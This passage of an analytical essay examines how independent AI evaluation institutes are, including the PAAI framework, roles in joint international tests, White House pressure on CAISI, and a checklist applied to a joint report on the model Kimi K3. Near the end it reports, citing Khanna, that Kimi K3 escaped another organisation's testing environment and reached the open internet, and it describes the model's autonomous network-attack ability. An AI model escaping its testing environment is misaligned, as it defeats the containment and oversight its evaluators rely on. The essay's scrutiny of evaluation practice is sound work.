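Adan and colleagues address this gap with a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the right to decide what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and models that the test needs. An evaluator has this control only if a provider can't withdraw these resources at will.

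An institute that designs tests but depends on others to run them is engaged in "dependent innovation". One that only runs other people's tests has "execution without design". When an institute supplies translations or data but has no authority over designing or running the tests, Adan and colleagues call it "extractive collaboration". An institute with at least some authority over both can work independently within the limits of its budget.

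They first applied this to twelve African evaluation projects. Design authority alone never gave an evaluator more than partial independence. For example, Masakhane, an African research community, designed a benchmark called Uhura but tested OpenAI's models with free credits that OpenAI could withdraw. More hardware doesn't always solve the problem. A Spanish team needed only one ordinary graphics card to test an AI system on ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, but those hospitals had no part in the design or analysis.

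Adan and colleagues then coded each member's role in the International Network's three published joint exercises. This gave 29 records, because the US skipped the third exercise. The table shows how often each institute took on a task, out of the exercises in which it has a recorded role.

| Institutes | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the UK | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
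| Japan and the US | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Never |
| France | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Never |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Never |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | Never | Never |
| Kenya | Never | 1 of 2 | Never |
| Canada | Never | Never | Never |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya annotated and analysed Kiswahili answers in the second exercise. In the third, the lead institute ran Kenya's new fraud tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. France, South Korea and Australia also designed new parts of that exercise, but they ran models themselves. The automated judges were among the least reliable in Kiswahili, and the Kenyan participants, who were best placed to notice the judges' mistakes, had little control over the judges.

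Canada has a much higher income than Kenya, but its record is very similar. It translated and annotated, and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, without any recorded model runs. The division therefore seems to come partly from how the Network organises joint work.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge limits to this finding. They worked from published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's, so some roles may have gone unreported. The pilot report names only its three leaders, which lowers everyone else's totals. It is also unclear from the documents whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models, and both may have preferred to specialise. Three researchers agreed on the coding through discussion and did not publish how often they had disagreed. The link between infrastructure and independence follows partly from their definitions, since they count the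 ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

The table also counts appearances, not the amount of work, so a small variation on a test counts as much as a whole new set of tasks. It still shows that readers can learn very little from the logos on a joint report about who could have repeated the test.

Most of the remedies would require only modest changes. Each participant could lead the testing for one type of harm, including the scoring, and run some tests on its own computers. The partners could also let every participant publish separately and reuse the tasks afterwards. Most of the models in these exercises had open weights, so Kenya could have tested them itself without the developers' approval, though it would have needed computing power and permission to reuse the test material.

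### Direction from the White House

Adan and colleagues' definition requires an independent evaluator to be free from undue influence by the developer and by whoever supplies its infrastructure. Developers supply the models that CAISI tests, while the US government funds CAISI and appoints its leaders. Political pressure, like commercial pressure, can therefore compromise a test.

Pressure on CAISI built up over several months. Around April 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the centre, according to Reuters, citing The Information. In April the White House also removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer notes that observers attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. In June Cairncross and other officials reportedly stopped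 CAISI's public reports. Under the plan that The Information described in October, three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, so Cairncross would supervise the people who write the reports he had reportedly helped to stop.

Critics told the Associated Press in November that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions. It said in a statement that the president had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

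A White House official gave The Information a more direct defence, saying that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This argument has some force. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the June order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A developer loses time if it has to prepare the same model for two agencies, and someone with authority over both could combine the tests.

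But coordination requires control only over who tests which model and when, not over what the testers conclude or publish. Under AEF-1, CAISI lacks autonomy over how it presents its results if the White House can stop a report, however good CAISI's access is. In Adan and colleagues' terms, CAISI can design its own tests but depends on companies for private models and on politicians for money and leadership, and either can withdraw their support. The recorded interventions concern appointments and publication. No altered finding has come to light, though outsiders would be unlikely to notice one.

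The same problem affects the classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error.

Moving CAISI out of government wouldn't necessarily help, since it would lose access to classified information. AISI is also part of a ministry, yet it published its results on OpenAI's newest models. National statistics offices may be a better example to follow. They belong to the government but publish on dates fixed in advance, so ministers can't quietly hold back a bad number. Fixed dates didn't stop President Trump from dismissing the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after weak employment figures, but the public had already seen the figures, and the bureau continued to publish.

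CAISI could do something similar by announcing a publication date at the start of each test. A security agency could still object to a passage, but it would have to do so in writing and say whether the reason was a hazard, a trade secret or something else.

### A checklist, applied to one report

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is a good report to try this on because it is recent, short and technically careful. It only just counts as a joint evaluation. There is no record that Moonshot took part, but CAISI and AISI probably needed American developers' help to switch off the safeguards on the American models they compared with Kimi K3.

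| Question | What NIST's page states | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did they test? | The model's name and release date, but no exact version or host | Partly |
| What access did they have? | Safeguards off for closed American models; Kimi K3's hosting limited the choice of tests | Partly |
| How long did they have? | Nothing on working time; the page appeared seven days after the model | No |
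| How hard did they try? | Ten attempts at a simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens; little on prompts or tools | Partly |
| How did they score it? | Milestones on 41 tasks and steps completed out of 32 | Yes |
| How uncertain are the results? | 95% intervals for the benchmark scores, but none for the network attack | Partly |
| What did they leave out? | Nothing on redactions | No |
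| Who approved the text? | Nothing; an update on 12 August has no explanation | No |
| Can others repeat it? | The 41 tasks come from a public benchmark; some of the other material is private | Partly |
| Could it affect the release? | It came out four days before the deadline for the weights | In time, but without visible effect |

The main conclusion, that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, looks sound. On the 41 tasks, which involve weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the leading models did so on 20 tasks on average.

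The evidence from the network attack test is weaker. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, so the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The two most reliable models succeeded in 6 and 7 attempts. If all the models were equally good, a difference as large as 1 against 7 would occur in about 2% of such comparisons, and 1 against 6 in about 6%.

The institutes also state that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, with 32% against 24% on the 41 tasks. If these were simple success rates on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, more than the 8-point gap. Comparing the models task by task would be more precise, and Kimi K3 also got further in the network attack (step 17 against step 11 on average), so the ranking is probably right. But it is less certain than the comparison with the American models.

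The institutes are frank about other limits. They call the results preliminary and explain that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in. They did not test what the model does without being asked. That omission proved important in August when, according to Khanna, Kimi K3 escaped from another organisation's testing environment and reached the open internet.

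Moonshot couldn't soften the text, but the two governments had interests of their own. CAISI's mandate includes assessing the state of international competition and securing American dominance of technical standards, so a finding that a Chinese model lags behind is convenient for it. Involving a second government's institute offers some protection against bias, because AISI would probably object if CAISI distorted the numbers. The public benchmark also helps, because anyone with enough computing power could run it on the released weights. The report also includes the finding, unwelcome to Washington, that a model about to become freely available could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own. An equally detailed CAISI report on a new American model would be a better check on bias.
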